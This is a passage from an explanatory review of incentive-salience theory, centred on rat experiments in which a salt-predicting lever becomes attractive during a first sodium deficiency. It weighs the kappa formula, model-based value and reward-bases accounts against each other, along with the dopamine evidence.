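This difference could separate the two theories. Zhang and colleagues note that the multiplying form matches quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula economists use for impatience, which gives the immediate reward a special weight and keeps the usual discounts on later ones. They have tried a version of the two-cue test with sugar cues and stimulant drugs. They also suggest that an appetite might change the discount factor itself. As long as the factor stays positive, this could make the light's value of −1.8 more or less negative, but it couldn't make the light attractive.

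### Does kappa explain anything?

Suppose that our sodium-deficient rat nibbles the salt lever as eagerly as it would nibble a lever worth +3. If we set kappa at 148, the formula gives +3. If the rat had merely stopped avoiding the lever, we could have set kappa at 7.4, and if it had avoided the lever twice as strongly as before, at about 0.14. Because the logarithm of kappa can be any number, the adding form can fit every possible result from one cue and one test.

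This is a serious objection to treating the formula as an explanation. It repeats the charge of circularity, with a fitted number in place of the word "wanting".

The choice between the two forms gives the model more freedom to fit the data. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* recommends multiplying when a cue becomes more or less attractive without its value changing sign, and adding when the sign reverses. But we often learn whether the sign has reversed only by running the experiment, in which case we would be choosing the equation to fit the result.

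Zhang and colleagues apply both forms to the same data from their salt experiment, in which neurons fired little for the salt cue at first and strongly once the rats were short of sodium. They favour the adding form here because salt changes from nasty to nice. But they also note that a neuron can't fire at a rate below zero, so the signal might only have gone from nothing to high, and in that case they think multiplying would be enough. Multiplying would work if the cue had some small positive value to begin with, but not if its value was exactly zero, since no multiplier can raise zero.

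We can answer the objection by measuring kappa somewhere else first. For example, we could train rats with two levers, one that comes before strong salt, worth −2, and another before weaker salt, worth −1. We then deplete the rats' sodium and test them with the strong-salt lever only. If its pull rises to +3, the logarithm of kappa is 5. If a single kappa applies to salt, the weak-salt lever must have a pull of +4 at the same level of deficiency, and we can test this without adjusting anything.

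The prediction that rats badly in need of salt will prefer the lever that signals less of it could easily be false. If they preferred the strong-salt lever, the adding form with one kappa for salt would be wrong. A defender could keep that form by giving each concentration its own kappa, but the formula would then do little more than describe the rats' observed choices.

An experimenter could also relate kappa directly to the body by measuring how much sodium each rat had lost and using some of the rats to estimate how kappa depends on that loss. The experimenter could then use this relation to predict how the other rats will behave. The kappas in the published simulations can't be used this way, because Zhang and colleagues picked them for illustration.

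Any such test also needs a scale for the pull. We can rank pulls by counting nibbles, but we have no reason to assume that ten nibbles show twice the pull of five. If all the values are positive, stretching the scale can make an addition look like a multiplication. The change from avoidance to approach is better evidence because an experimenter can recognize a change of sign without knowing whether the new value should be +1 or +3, and this may be the best reason for using salt.

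The rival model also has adjustable parameters. McClure and colleagues set their dopamine block at 0.2 and 0.4, in arbitrary units, to imitate the pimozide results. But researchers can estimate the model's parameters from some of the trials and use them to predict the rest. They can't check kappa this way when the only evidence is a single first encounter with a cue in a new bodily state.

The kappa model also makes some predictions that hold for any value of kappa. The change must be immediate, the old response must return when the need has passed, and the early light must keep its learned sign. Most of the model's scientific content is in these predictions rather than in its ability to produce +3 from −2.

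Zhang and colleagues called their model an incremental step, "not meant as a finished model", and listed how particular kappas are matched to their cues among the unsolved problems. In 2014, Dayan and Berridge described the model as "phenomenological", meaning that it describes how a cue's pull changes but offers no hypothesis about the internal process behind the change. Berridge co-wrote both papers, so he was partly judging his own work. He and Dayan added that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive algorithm for the process.

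For the dispute about learned value, the missing algorithm matters more than the free parameter. A brain could get from −2 to +3 by adding something to a stored number, or by ignoring that number and recalculating the value of salt to a body that lacks sodium. For a single lever followed at once by salt, the formula gives the same result in both cases.

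## The salt experiments: a cue revalued in a bodily state never felt before

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment on twelve rats that learned to avoid a lever predicting salt and then ran short of sodium. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who proposed the addiction theory with Berridge.) The rats approached the lever the first time they saw it in this new state, although the salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them. A cached value can't produce that behaviour, so the case for telling incentive salience apart from learned value depends heavily on how sound the experiment is.

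### Why sodium?

The test needs a bodily state that is new to the rat, which rules out hunger. Ordinary rat food contains plenty of salt, so a laboratory rat almost never runs short of sodium.

Experimenters can create a sodium shortage with two injections. Furosemide, a diuretic, makes the rat lose sodium in its urine, and deoxycorticosterone acts like aldosterone, a hormone that helps signal the shortage to the brain. By the next day the rat has a strong appetite for salt.

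As well as being new to the rat, the deficiency should turn avoidance of the cue into approach, which general excitement can't easily explain.

### What rats did for salt before the lever experiment

The idea of testing rats in their first sodium deficiency dates from the 1960s. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes an experiment that Krieckhaus and Wolf published in 1968. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. Three groups each received a different sodium salt in solution, and the other three received potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. Krieckhaus and Wolf then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything.

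The deficient rats that had once pressed for sodium pressed two to three times more than the rest. Two other groups, trained with table salt or water and tested with normal sodium levels, pressed no more than the deficient rats that had never earned sodium. So the extra pressing required both a history with sodium and a present need for it. As controls, the potassium and calcium groups show that deficient rats don't simply work for any mineral solution they have had before.

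But these rats had earned the salt by pressing the lever, so they may have pressed because they found the lever attractive or because they remembered what pressing it used to bring. We can't tell which from the number of presses.

Later experiments used flavours and places as cues. Fudim found in 1978 that sodium-deficient rats drank more of an almond or banana solution that he had earlier paired with salt. Berridge and Schulkin reported in 1989 that a taste associated with salt became more palatable during sodium depletion. In Stouffer and White's *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in the next on alternate days. When both compartments were empty, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt, while normal rats preferred the other. The preferences reversed when the experimenters switched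 which rats were deprived.

Robinson and Berridge thought these findings left open whether a deficient rat found the salt compartment itself attractive or returned only because the place signaled a way to relieve its distress. They also thought it unclear whether the change was powerful enough to overcome a strong learned aversion.

### The lever experiment

Robinson and Berridge delivered solutions through a thin tube implanted in each rat's mouth, because rats will not usually drink 9% salt, which is about three times as salty as sea water. One lever slid out of the wall with its own sound and predicted a squirt of the salt solution. Another came out of the opposite wall with a different sound and predicted 17% sugar solution. A third lever predicted nothing.

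During training, the rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall while it was extended. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the two injections, and the next day they showed the rats the levers without any solution.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. That percentage exaggerates the change, because rats that avoid a lever hardly ever push it down. One rat went to the lever's location before it appeared, and afterwards all the rats stayed within 8 cm of it. Robinson and Berridge had screened most of the rats beforehand for sign-tracking and goal-tracking, and both kinds changed equally.

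The change was specific to the salt lever. The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still almost entirely ignored the lever that predicted nothing. If sodium deficiency had simply made them restless or drawn to levers in general, they should have paid more attention to that lever too.

More than 80% of the rats also made "liking" faces, such as sticking out their tongues, towards the end of the salt lever's presentations. "Wanting" and "liking" changed in the same direction at about the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate them.

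Robinson and Berridge let the rats taste the salt again only after this test, when they presented the lever followed by the solution. The rats now mostly liked the solution, but their attraction to the lever did not rise further. Either the revaluation had been complete from the start, or the rats were already responding as strongly as they could. That night the rats drank 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state, which confirms that the injections had worked.

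Several days later, after the rats' sodium levels had recovered, Robinson and Berridge tested the levers again without any solution. The salt lever now attracted the rats much less, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the deficiency. Robinson and Berridge call the return to avoidance partial, but in the caption to their graph they describe the lever's value as falling to about its original level.

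A full return to avoidance would have supported the kappa formula, which leaves the learned value intact. A partial return is harder to interpret, because the lever had in the meantime been followed by salt the rats liked. Ordinary learning from that salt could have raised the stored value and left the lever less repellent than before. A cleaner test would restore the rats' sodium without ever letting them taste the strong salt while deficient.

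Separate stored values for the normal and deficient conditions could also explain the return to avoidance, though not the first approach.

### Which parts of the brain were active?

In another 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of activity. Three groups were short of sodium. The first saw the salt lever, the second saw no lever, and the third tasted salt. A fourth group was in its normal condition. The table compares the sodium-deficient rats that saw the lever with the normal rats. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not truly differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

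| Brain region | Increase in Fos | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front half of the medial shell | 1,700% | 0.004 |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | over 600% | 0.006 |
| Infralimbic cortex | over 550% | 0.021 |
| Ventral tegmental area | over 450% | 0.033 |
| Nucleus accumbens, core | large, no percentage given | 0.035 |
| Nucleus accumbens, rear half of the medial shell | roughly tripled | 0.039 |
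| Orbitofrontal cortex | over 333% | 0.111 |

The orbitofrontal increase was not significant, although the paper's opening summary lists this region among those with elevated Fos. Some increases in the other groups were also not significant. In rats that were deficient but saw no lever, Fos in the lateral hypothalamus rose by over 300% (p = 0.162). In rats that tasted salt, the increases in the front half of the ventral pallidum (p = 0.058) and the infralimbic cortex (p = 0.089) narrowly missed significance.

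The groups were small, with about five rats each, and Robinson and Berridge compared many regions. A strict correction for the seven comparisons in the table would require a p-value below about 0.007. Only the top two rows would meet that threshold, which leaves out the ventral tegmental area, where many of the dopamine neurons are.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever and the deficiency together activated these regions as neither would have alone. The design can't quite establish that, because none of the four groups saw the salt lever while their sodium was normal. Deficiency without the lever also raised Fos in the accumbens core by over 500%. The main text gives percentages but no significance test for the difference between deficient rats that saw the lever and those that did not.

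### Neurons that respond to a sound

In an experiment published in 2009, Tindell and colleagues had already recorded individual neurons in both bodily states, which avoids the problem of the missing group. They used tones instead of levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes one tone that predicted the triple-seawater salt solution, another that predicted sugar and a third that predicted nothing. They recorded from the ventral pallidum, a small region that relays signals from the nucleus accumbens to the rest of the brain.

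In the normal state, only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly. After the rats' first sodium depletion, but before they had tasted salt in that state, the salt tone made the neurons fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone did. Firing to the sugar tone and the meaningless tone did not increase.

A rat can't approach and nibble a tone as it can a lever, so the extra firing is unlikely to be a by-product of approach. But this also means we can't use approach to show that the tone had become attractive. Tindell and colleagues interpret the firing as "wanting", but neurons in the same region also respond to the pleasantness of tastes. A critic could say the neurons were signalling the expected value of the salt, which had just risen.

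It is also uncertain whether these particular neurons make a rat seek salt. Neuronline's *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning* summarizes an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which rats learned that one chamber contained sugar and another contained salt. When rats trained this way are depleted of sodium for the first time, they normally spend more time in the salt chamber, even when it is empty. Using light to suppress neurons in the front and central part of the ventral pallidum during this test reduced the extra time in the salt chamber, but suppressing neurons in the rear part had no effect.

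Tindell and colleagues had recorded from the rear part, so the neurons whose firing changed may reflect the salt cue's new value without being needed for the rat to act on it. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a tone and a chamber are different kinds of cue. The front part fits the other evidence better, because Robinson and Berridge also found one of their two most reliable increases in Fos there.

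### Is dopamine responsible?

According to incentive salience theory, "wanting" depends on the dopamine system. If so, we might expect a salt cue that suddenly attracts a salt-deficient rat to trigger a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at the first encounter. Fos measurements can't test this, because they show that midbrain neurons were active but not how much dopamine they released or when.

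Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, measured these bursts directly. When rats were short of sodium, strong salt solution released dopamine in the accumbens whether or not they had experienced salt in that state before. But the response to a cue for salt developed only after extensive experience with salt at a time when it was rewarding. Once learned, this response appeared only when the rats needed sodium.

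The dopamine response to the cue is therefore first acquired much as a cached value would be. Its later switching on and off does little to distinguish between incentive salience, model-based value and separate stored values for each bodily state, because all three could produce it.

This is awkward for the theory. Robinson and Berridge's rats had no rewarding experience of strong salt, yet they gnawed at the salt lever. If Cone and colleagues' result applies to those rats, something other than a burst of dopamine in the accumbens attracted them to the lever, at least for salt.

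A defender could reasonably reply that bodily state could change how the brain responds to dopamine that is already there, or how long the dopamine lasts, without changing the burst that a cue produces. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors*, a review of salt appetite, reports that sodium depletion and aldosterone both reduce the activity of the dopamine transporter in the accumbens. The transporter removes dopamine after its release, so a less active one should let the same amount act for longer. But this doesn't show that the change made the salt lever attractive. An experimenter could test that by recording dopamine when the lever first appears during a new sodium deficiency, or by blocking dopamine receptors just before it appears.

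Research on salt appetite in general gives the dopamine account only patchy support. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, describe the earlier evidence on midbrain dopamine cells as inconclusive. Some experimenters had destroyed dopamine terminals throughout the brain without abolishing salt appetite, while others had found that sodium depletion changes the structure of neurons in the accumbens. Verharen and colleagues found that sodium deficiency changes how midbrain dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt. This agrees with Cone and colleagues' finding about the outcome, but it is not evidence about cues.

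In *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption*, sodium-deficient mice could eat jellies with three concentrations of salt. Exciting their midbrain dopamine neurons with light made them eat less of the saltiest jelly during the first ten minutes. If more dopamine simply meant more "wanting" of salt, they should have eaten more.

However, the stimulation began five minutes before the mice got the jelly and was not tied to a salt cue. The stimulation could have made other things in the cage more attractive instead, and how much an animal eats is not the same as how strongly a cue attracts it. The result counts against the simple idea that dopamine increases appetite for whatever the body needs, but it is much weaker evidence about the lever.

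None of this changes what the rats did, or helps a cached value explain it. But the theory also specifies which brain system changes a cue's value, and for salt the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the value can change instantly.

### How far can we trust the lever result?

The experiment used only twelve rats, and the main comparison of approach seems to have used fewer. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because essentially all the rats changed from avoiding the lever to approaching it. A larger worry is that every rat went through the same procedure, so any peculiarity in it would affect them all.

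One such peculiarity is that the rats had already learned to nibble a metal lever for sugar, and most had met another lever in the earlier screening, where it predicted a sugar pellet. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that this may have helped. In its first sodium deficiency, a rat that had never found a lever attractive might only tolerate the salt lever, or search the floor for salt. If so, the experiment would still show instant revaluation, but it would provide less evidence about why the new value takes the form of nibbling.

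The lever that predicted nothing only partly removes this worry, because it brought no liquid, while the salt and sugar levers each brought a squirt. A diuretic also removes water from the body, so a deficient rat might be drawn to any lever that brings something to drink. The sugar lever didn't become more attractive, but the rats already approached it so eagerly that there may have been little room for an increase.

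A fourth lever that predicted an equally nasty solution without sodium, such as strong potassium chloride or quinine, could settle the matter. If sodium-deficient rats still avoided it while approaching the salt lever, the change would have to depend on what the salt lever predicted. Krieckhaus and Wolf's potassium and calcium groups come closest to this control, and their results make it likely that rats would keep avoiding the fourth lever.

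The general finding has stronger independent support than the lever result. Stouffer and White, and Chang and colleagues, showed that salt-deficient rats seek out places they associate with salt, and Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats had pressed for it decades earlier. Neither place experiment repeated the lever test, and neither began with a cue that the rats fled from, because the rats drank the salt voluntarily during training. Chang's team was also not entirely independent, since it included Kyle Smith, who had worked with Tindell and Berridge on the earlier recordings.

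Some theorists outside that group have accepted the salt findings. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which presents a model of how the basal ganglia select actions, treats the cue's change in value in a never-felt state as a good fit to incentive salience theory. This shows that the result is influential, but a model built to reproduce a finding isn't further evidence for it.

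### Does it happen with anything besides salt?

Responses to cues for other rewards do change with bodily state. *Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses* cites experiments in which food cues released more dopamine in food-deprived animals than in sated ones, and water deprivation amplified the response to water cues. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release quickly fell for the reward the rats had just had, and after they had filled up on food, it also rose for the sugar.

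These results make it unlikely that salt is the only reward whose value depends on the body's needs. But the animals had all been hungry, thirsty or full before, so a stored value for each familiar condition might explain the changes. The salt experiments rule out that explanation because they use a bodily state the animal has never felt, and extending them properly would need another such state.

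Such states are hard to find among natural appetites because the animal must never have had the need before, but its brain must respond appropriately when the need arises. Sodium probably meets both conditions because rats are born with some of the necessary knowledge.

### What a rat knows about salt from birth

Spector describes an experiment by Handal in which sodium-deficient rats tasted a pure salt solution for the first time. They began licking vigorously within seconds, far too soon to have learned that it was restoring their sodium. They did the same for sodium bicarbonate but hardly licked potassium or calcium chloride. Rats also treat lithium salts almost exactly like sodium, although lithium doesn't correct the deficiency. So they recognize a taste, which in nature is a reliable sign of sodium.

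*Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* identifies part of the circuit behind this, a group of brainstem neurons that become active when the body is depleted of sodium. Activating these neurons with light made animals drink a concentrated salt solution that they would normally avoid and eat rock salt.

Experience may still play a part. In *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite*, injections of aldosterone made both domestic and wild rats drink more salt solution. But rats with constant access to salt solution from birth did not respond to the hormone unless they had first gone without the solution for some time. The proposed explanation is that growing rats learn to connect a rise in aldosterone with taking in sodium.

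If that is right, the usual assumption that laboratory rats have never felt a need for sodium is a little too strong, since they may have had many slight shortages between meals. A cached value for the lever would still not explain the results, because the lever had never appeared during a shortage, except perhaps one too mild to stop the rats from avoiding it. The rats could, however, have learned that saltiness is good when aldosterone is high.

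Whether inborn or learned early, this knowledge concerns only the taste. The rats had to learn during training, when the salt was disgusting, that a particular lever with a particular tone meant salt, and their brains later had to combine this with the new value of the salty taste.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, show how a brain could work out that worth. In their model, the body has an ideal sodium level and a penalty for being away from it. The reward from a drink is how much it reduces that penalty. Suppose the ideal is 10, a drink adds 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the ideal. For a rat at 6, the penalty falls from 16 to 9, so the drink is worth +7. For a rat at 10, the penalty rises from 0 to 1, so the same drink is worth −1. In the model,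 the rat has an inborn estimate of how much sodium a salty taste will provide, so the calculation works from the first sip.

The model doesn't explain why the rats approached the lever, however. It updates the stored value of an act only after the rat performs it and tastes the result, so a newly deficient rat would have to drink before it started seeking salt. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever without drinking anything. To produce that behaviour, the brain must combine its memory that the lever leads to saltiness with an estimate of what saltiness is now worth, which looks very much like computing a model-based value.

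## Does a prediction of the outcome explain revaluation?

While their sodium was still normal, the rats must have learned something about the salt lever that later let them treat it as attractive. Dayan and Berridge argue that what they had learned was a model of the world, though perhaps a very small one. The argument has four steps:

1. The salt lever became attractive before the rats had tasted salt in their new bodily state, so new experience of the outcome can't explain the change.
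2. Only the salt lever changed. Something in the rats' brains must have connected sodium deficiency with that lever and no other.
3. A stored value can't make this connection. A lever worth −2 might predict strong salt, bitter quinine or a mild shock, and the number is the same in each case.
4. The rats must therefore have learned which outcome the lever predicts, and knowing what comes after what is having a model.

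The first three steps are hard to dispute if the brain stores only one value for each lever. Whether the fourth holds depends on how much a brain must know before we call its knowledge a model.

Knowing that the lever predicts saltiness isn't enough to make the lever attractive to a rat. Dayan and Berridge describe a model-based calculation as a search along the branches of a tree, where the leaf at the end of each branch is the estimated value of an outcome. The rats remembered intense saltiness only as nasty, so "a new leaf would be required somehow to bud". Rats' inborn response to salt could supply that new value if predicting the taste engages the same brain circuits as tasting it.

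Other experiments also suggest that cues call particular outcomes to mind. Dayan and Berridge cite work by Holland in which animals that became ill after encountering a cue for a food developed an aversion to the food itself, although it had not been present. They also cite a study of blocking. If a light already predicts a reward and experimenters add a tone without changing the reward, an animal normally learns little about the tone because the tone predicts nothing new. But the animal learns about the tone if the experimenters switch to a different reward of equal value when they add it. A brain that tracked only value would register no prediction error here, so the animals must have noticed which reward they were getting.

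### What the kappa formula takes for granted

The kappa formula seems to avoid all this, because it starts from a cached value and adjusts it. In an appendix, Dayan and Berridge list what a brain would need in order to use the formula. They consider the form that multiplies:

Pull = κ*r* + γ*V*(next)

To choose the right kappa, the brain must know which reward is coming. Kappa must also depend on both the old bodily state and the new one, since a rat that learned about salt when slightly deficient would need a smaller correction than one that learned with normal sodium. The brain must separate the immediate reward, *r*, from the rest of the cached value, and it must know what comes next to look up *V*(next). Dayan and Berridge point out that having a model means knowing the reward in each circumstance and which circumstance follows which.

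If a little sugar, worth +1, always arrives one step after the salt, the lever's cached value is −2 + 0.9 × 1, or −1.1. If a bodily change then makes the salt only a tenth as nasty, kappa is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9, or +0.7, so the lever should now attract the rat. But a brain that had stored only the −1.1 could apply kappa only to that total, which would give −0.11.

The appendix somewhat overstates what the brain must know about the next step, because the formula may not need a map of what follows the salt. If the rat had stored both the total of −1.1 and the immediate reward of −2, it could subtract to find the remainder, +0.9, without knowing that sugar was coming. The adding form needs even less information, because adding the logarithm of kappa to the immediate reward has the same effect as adding it to the total. Both forms still require the brain to know that the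 lever predicts salt and that the salt comes now, not later.

A full model-based calculation would revalue every reward the rat expects, but the kappa formula revalues only the immediate one. Dayan and Berridge therefore describe it as a shortcut that lies between the two methods, and compare it to a chess program that looks a few moves ahead and then relies on a rough estimate of how good the position is.

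The formula makes a sodium-deficient rat avoid a light that comes on before the salt lever because the salt lies one step beyond the point where the calculation stops. There is some evidence that animals' calculations do stop early. According to Dayan and Berridge, when an outcome changes in worth, cues that came directly before it also change in worth at once, but second-order cues, which the animal has met together with the first cue but never with the outcome, change less. They think these animals may simply have learned to respond to the second-order cue without predicting anything from it. In that case, the result would reflect a different kind of learning rather than a calculation that stops early.

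Instant revaluation therefore counts against a single cached value learned only from real outcomes, but not against model-based value.

A cached value could still explain the approach if the brain updated it before the test. Dayan and Berridge mention that a brain might use its model to retrain its cached values during sleep or quiet rest. The rats met the lever the day after their injections, so they might have rehearsed the sequence of lever and salt overnight and woken with a cached value of +3. This retraining would work only because the rats already knew that the lever led to salt. An experimenter could check for it by making rats salt-deficient as quickly as possible and testing them before they slept.

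### How small can the model be?

Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats whose neocortex had been removed still changed their response to something they had learned when they developed a new appetite for salt. "Model-based" suggests planning, which is usually attributed to the cortex, and many researchers associate model-based value with the orbitofrontal cortex. The experiment makes it hard to argue that revaluation requires that region. It doesn't show that rats without a neocortex would also run up to a salt lever they used to avoid.

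Pavlov's theory of stimulus substitution proposes a mechanism simple enough for such a brain, in which a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas as the outcome. A lever that predicts salt would then partly trigger the brain's response to saltiness, and sodium deficiency would change this response whether the lever or the salt had triggered it. The rat wouldn't need to imagine a sequence of events or hold anything in working memory.

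Pigeons provide some support, since they peck a lit key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. The cue only partly substitutes for the outcome, but Dayan and Berridge count this substitution as the simplest kind of model-based prediction. They leave open whether it works only when the outcome immediately follows the cue.

### One stored total for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, go further and argue that instant revaluation doesn't require a model at all. In their theory, the brain keeps several cached values for each cue instead of one. Each is a running total of how much of one kind of reward to expect, such as salt or sugar, and each has its own prediction error:

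δ(salt) = salt received + γ*V*(salt, next) − *V*(salt, now)

This is ordinary temporal-difference learning, except that it tracks an amount of salt and not how good the salt was. When the animal meets a cue, its brain multiplies each total by the present need for that reward, *m*, and adds up the results:

*V* = *m*(salt) × *V*(salt) + *m*(sugar) × *V*(sugar)

Suppose the salt lever brings two units of salt and the sugar lever two units of sugar. A rat with normal sodium has more than enough salt, so we set its need for salt at −1 and its need for sugar at +1. Sodium deficiency raises the need for salt to +1.5 and leaves the need for sugar at +1. We also include a light that comes on one step before the salt lever.

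| Cue | Salt total | Sugar total | Value with normal sodium | Value when deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt lever | 2 | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| Sugar lever | 0 | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Lever that predicts nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light before the salt lever | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 | +2.7 |

The salt lever changes from repellent to attractive the first time the sodium-deficient rat sees it, while its responses to the sugar lever and the meaningless lever stay the same. No stored total has changed, so the salt lever should repel the rat again once its sodium level recovers.

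A full model-based calculation and a separate total for salt would both give the light a value of +2.7, while the kappa formula gives −1.8. Testing rats with two cues in a row could therefore provide evidence against the kappa formula, but it couldn't show whether the rats had a full model or just a separate total for salt.

Millidge and colleagues simulated the salt experiment and reproduced the rats' change from avoidance to approach. They had to assume that the brain is wired from birth to keep a total for salt, and they scaled the simulated values to match the rats' behaviour. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism could work, not that rats use it. They suggest that the need for salt could equal the body's ideal level minus its present level, which would make it negative in a rat with too much salt and positive in a rat with too little. A brain that could work out this difference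 would give salt a positive value even in a deficiency it had never felt.

Whether this counts as a model depends partly on how the word is defined. Millidge and colleagues follow a 2005 definition by Daw, Niv and Dayan, under which a model-based animal has learned which circumstance follows which. Their simulated rat hasn't learned this, because it expects some salt after the lever appears but doesn't know whether the salt will come immediately or several steps later. But Dayan and Berridge regard predicting the identity of an outcome as the most basic form of model-based prediction, so they could fairly call the salt total a very simple model.

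Experimenters could test the more important difference. Suppose we train a rat with the light, then the lever, then salt. We next show it the lever many times without the light or salt, until it learns that the lever no longer leads to anything. Finally, we deplete its sodium and turn on the light. A rat with a full model would infer that the light leads to the lever and the lever leads to nothing, so it should ignore the light. A rat with separate totals would still have 1.8 stored for the light, because the light hasn't appeared since the lever stopped leading to salt, so it should approach the light.

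Separate totals also explain some kinds of revaluation poorly. If an animal becomes ill after eating one sweet food, it may avoid that food but still eat other sweet foods. A single need for sugar can't explain this, because lowering it would make every sweet food less attractive. The brain would need a total for each food and a way for illness to change the weight on only one. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their model works only for kinds of reward that the brain has singled out in advance.

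The paper compares separate totals with the successor representation, which stores how often each circumstance is likely to lead to every other one. An animal could combine this table with any new set of rewards and revalue everything at once, but the table takes much more memory. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, the successor representation needed 1,296 stored numbers and the separate totals needed 108, and the two methods did about equally well. Both would fail the test with the light, because the successor representation's table, like the separate totals, changes only with experience of the light.

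### Do brains keep separate totals?

If brains keep separate totals, some dopamine neurons should respond more to cues for one kind of reward than for another. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey that had learned which pictures predicted juice and which predicted banana. In seven of the neurons, the response to a picture's value depended on the kind of reward it predicted. They shuffled the juice and banana labels 1,000 times and never found as many as seven such neurons. One neuron fired below its normal rate when the monkey saw the picture for a large piece of banana, the monkey's second favourite reward.

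The data come from one animal, as Millidge and colleagues emphasize, and most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards. A monkey with a full model might also have neurons like these. But the recordings make it less plausible that dopamine carries only a single prediction error that ignores the type of reward. Research on fruit flies is consistent with this. The flies have no cortex, yet they adjust their behaviour to bodily need, and different dopamine neurons respond to sugar and to water.

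Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 homeostatic theory also makes reward depend on need. In it, as in Duriez and colleagues' model, a reward is anything that brings the body closer to its ideal condition. Because the theory treats all the body's needs together, it can explain why being deprived of one thing can make another less rewarding, as when a thirsty animal loses interest in dry food. Adding up separate totals can't explain this. But the theory has only one cached value for each cue or act, so it has the same trouble with the salt lever as Duriez and colleagues' model.

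In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, van Swieten and Bogacz start from a similar idea but divide the worth of an outcome into two parts. If *m* is how far the body is below its ideal level and *r* is how much the outcome adds, then its worth is

*U* = *mr* − *r*²/2

Van Swieten and Bogacz propose that the brain stores *r* and *r*²/2 in separate pathways and multiplies only *r* by the present need. That product is the benefit of meeting the need, and *r*²/2 is the harm of taking in too much. A cue's value can then change as soon as the need does.

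This gives a different answer from separate totals when the amounts are large. If a rat is four units short of sodium, one unit of salt is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and four units are worth 16 − 8 = 8. Eight units are worth 32 − 32 = 0, because they take the rat as far above its ideal level as it was below. Separate totals would give 4, 16 and 32. An experimenter could train rats with levers that signal different amounts of salt and test whether slightly deficient rats avoid the lever that signals the most.

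The model's account of learning is harder to reconcile with the salt experiments. Van Swieten and Bogacz found that their simulated animals reliably learned the right values for both pathways only if they experienced the outcome at varying levels of need. Robinson and Berridge's rats had received the salt only when their sodium levels were normal. The simulated rats did take more salt when deficient, but they had never found it disgusting, so the change was much easier to produce than a shift from disgust to appetite. With the settings used, the salt was worth −0.025 to a simulated rat with normal sodium and +0.875 to a deficient one.

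Neither model easily explains both the lever experiment and Cone and colleagues' finding that a salt cue learned at normal sodium levels later produced almost no dopamine burst in sodium-deficient rats. Van Swieten and Bogacz explain the weak dopamine response by assuming that animals learn little about rewards they don't need. Millidge and colleagues, who include Bogacz, use the same idea in one version of their model. In that version, learning speed is proportional to the square of the need, so an animal with a tenth of the need learns a hundred times more slowly.

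But Robinson and Berridge's rats had clearly learned about the salt lever. The models could explain both results if Cone's rats found the salt almost neutral, and so learned little, while Robinson and Berridge's rats found it very unpleasant. In the models, a need of −1 produces as much learning as a need of +1. That explanation seems doubtful, because rats with normal sodium levels usually dislike strong salt. It may be more likely that the dopamine burst and the knowledge a rat uses when it goes to the lever come from different kinds of learning.

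### When the rat has to taste it first

Even if rats can work out what salt is worth in a bodily state they have never felt, they often don't use this ability when they decide what to do. Dickinson and Balleine describe experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and the chain. Sugar water is much better than dry pellets for a thirsty rat, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

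Other rats had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before the training began, an experience called incentive learning that the first group lacked. In the test they strongly preferred the lever. Rats trained with weaker sugar water pressed more when thirsty even without this experience, probably because weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

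The contrast can appear within a single rat. In 1992, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever that gave them access to a food tray behind a flap. When he tested them full, they kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry did the reverse. So a change in hunger immediately affected how often the rats opened the flap, the response closer to the food, but affected lever pressing only after new experience.

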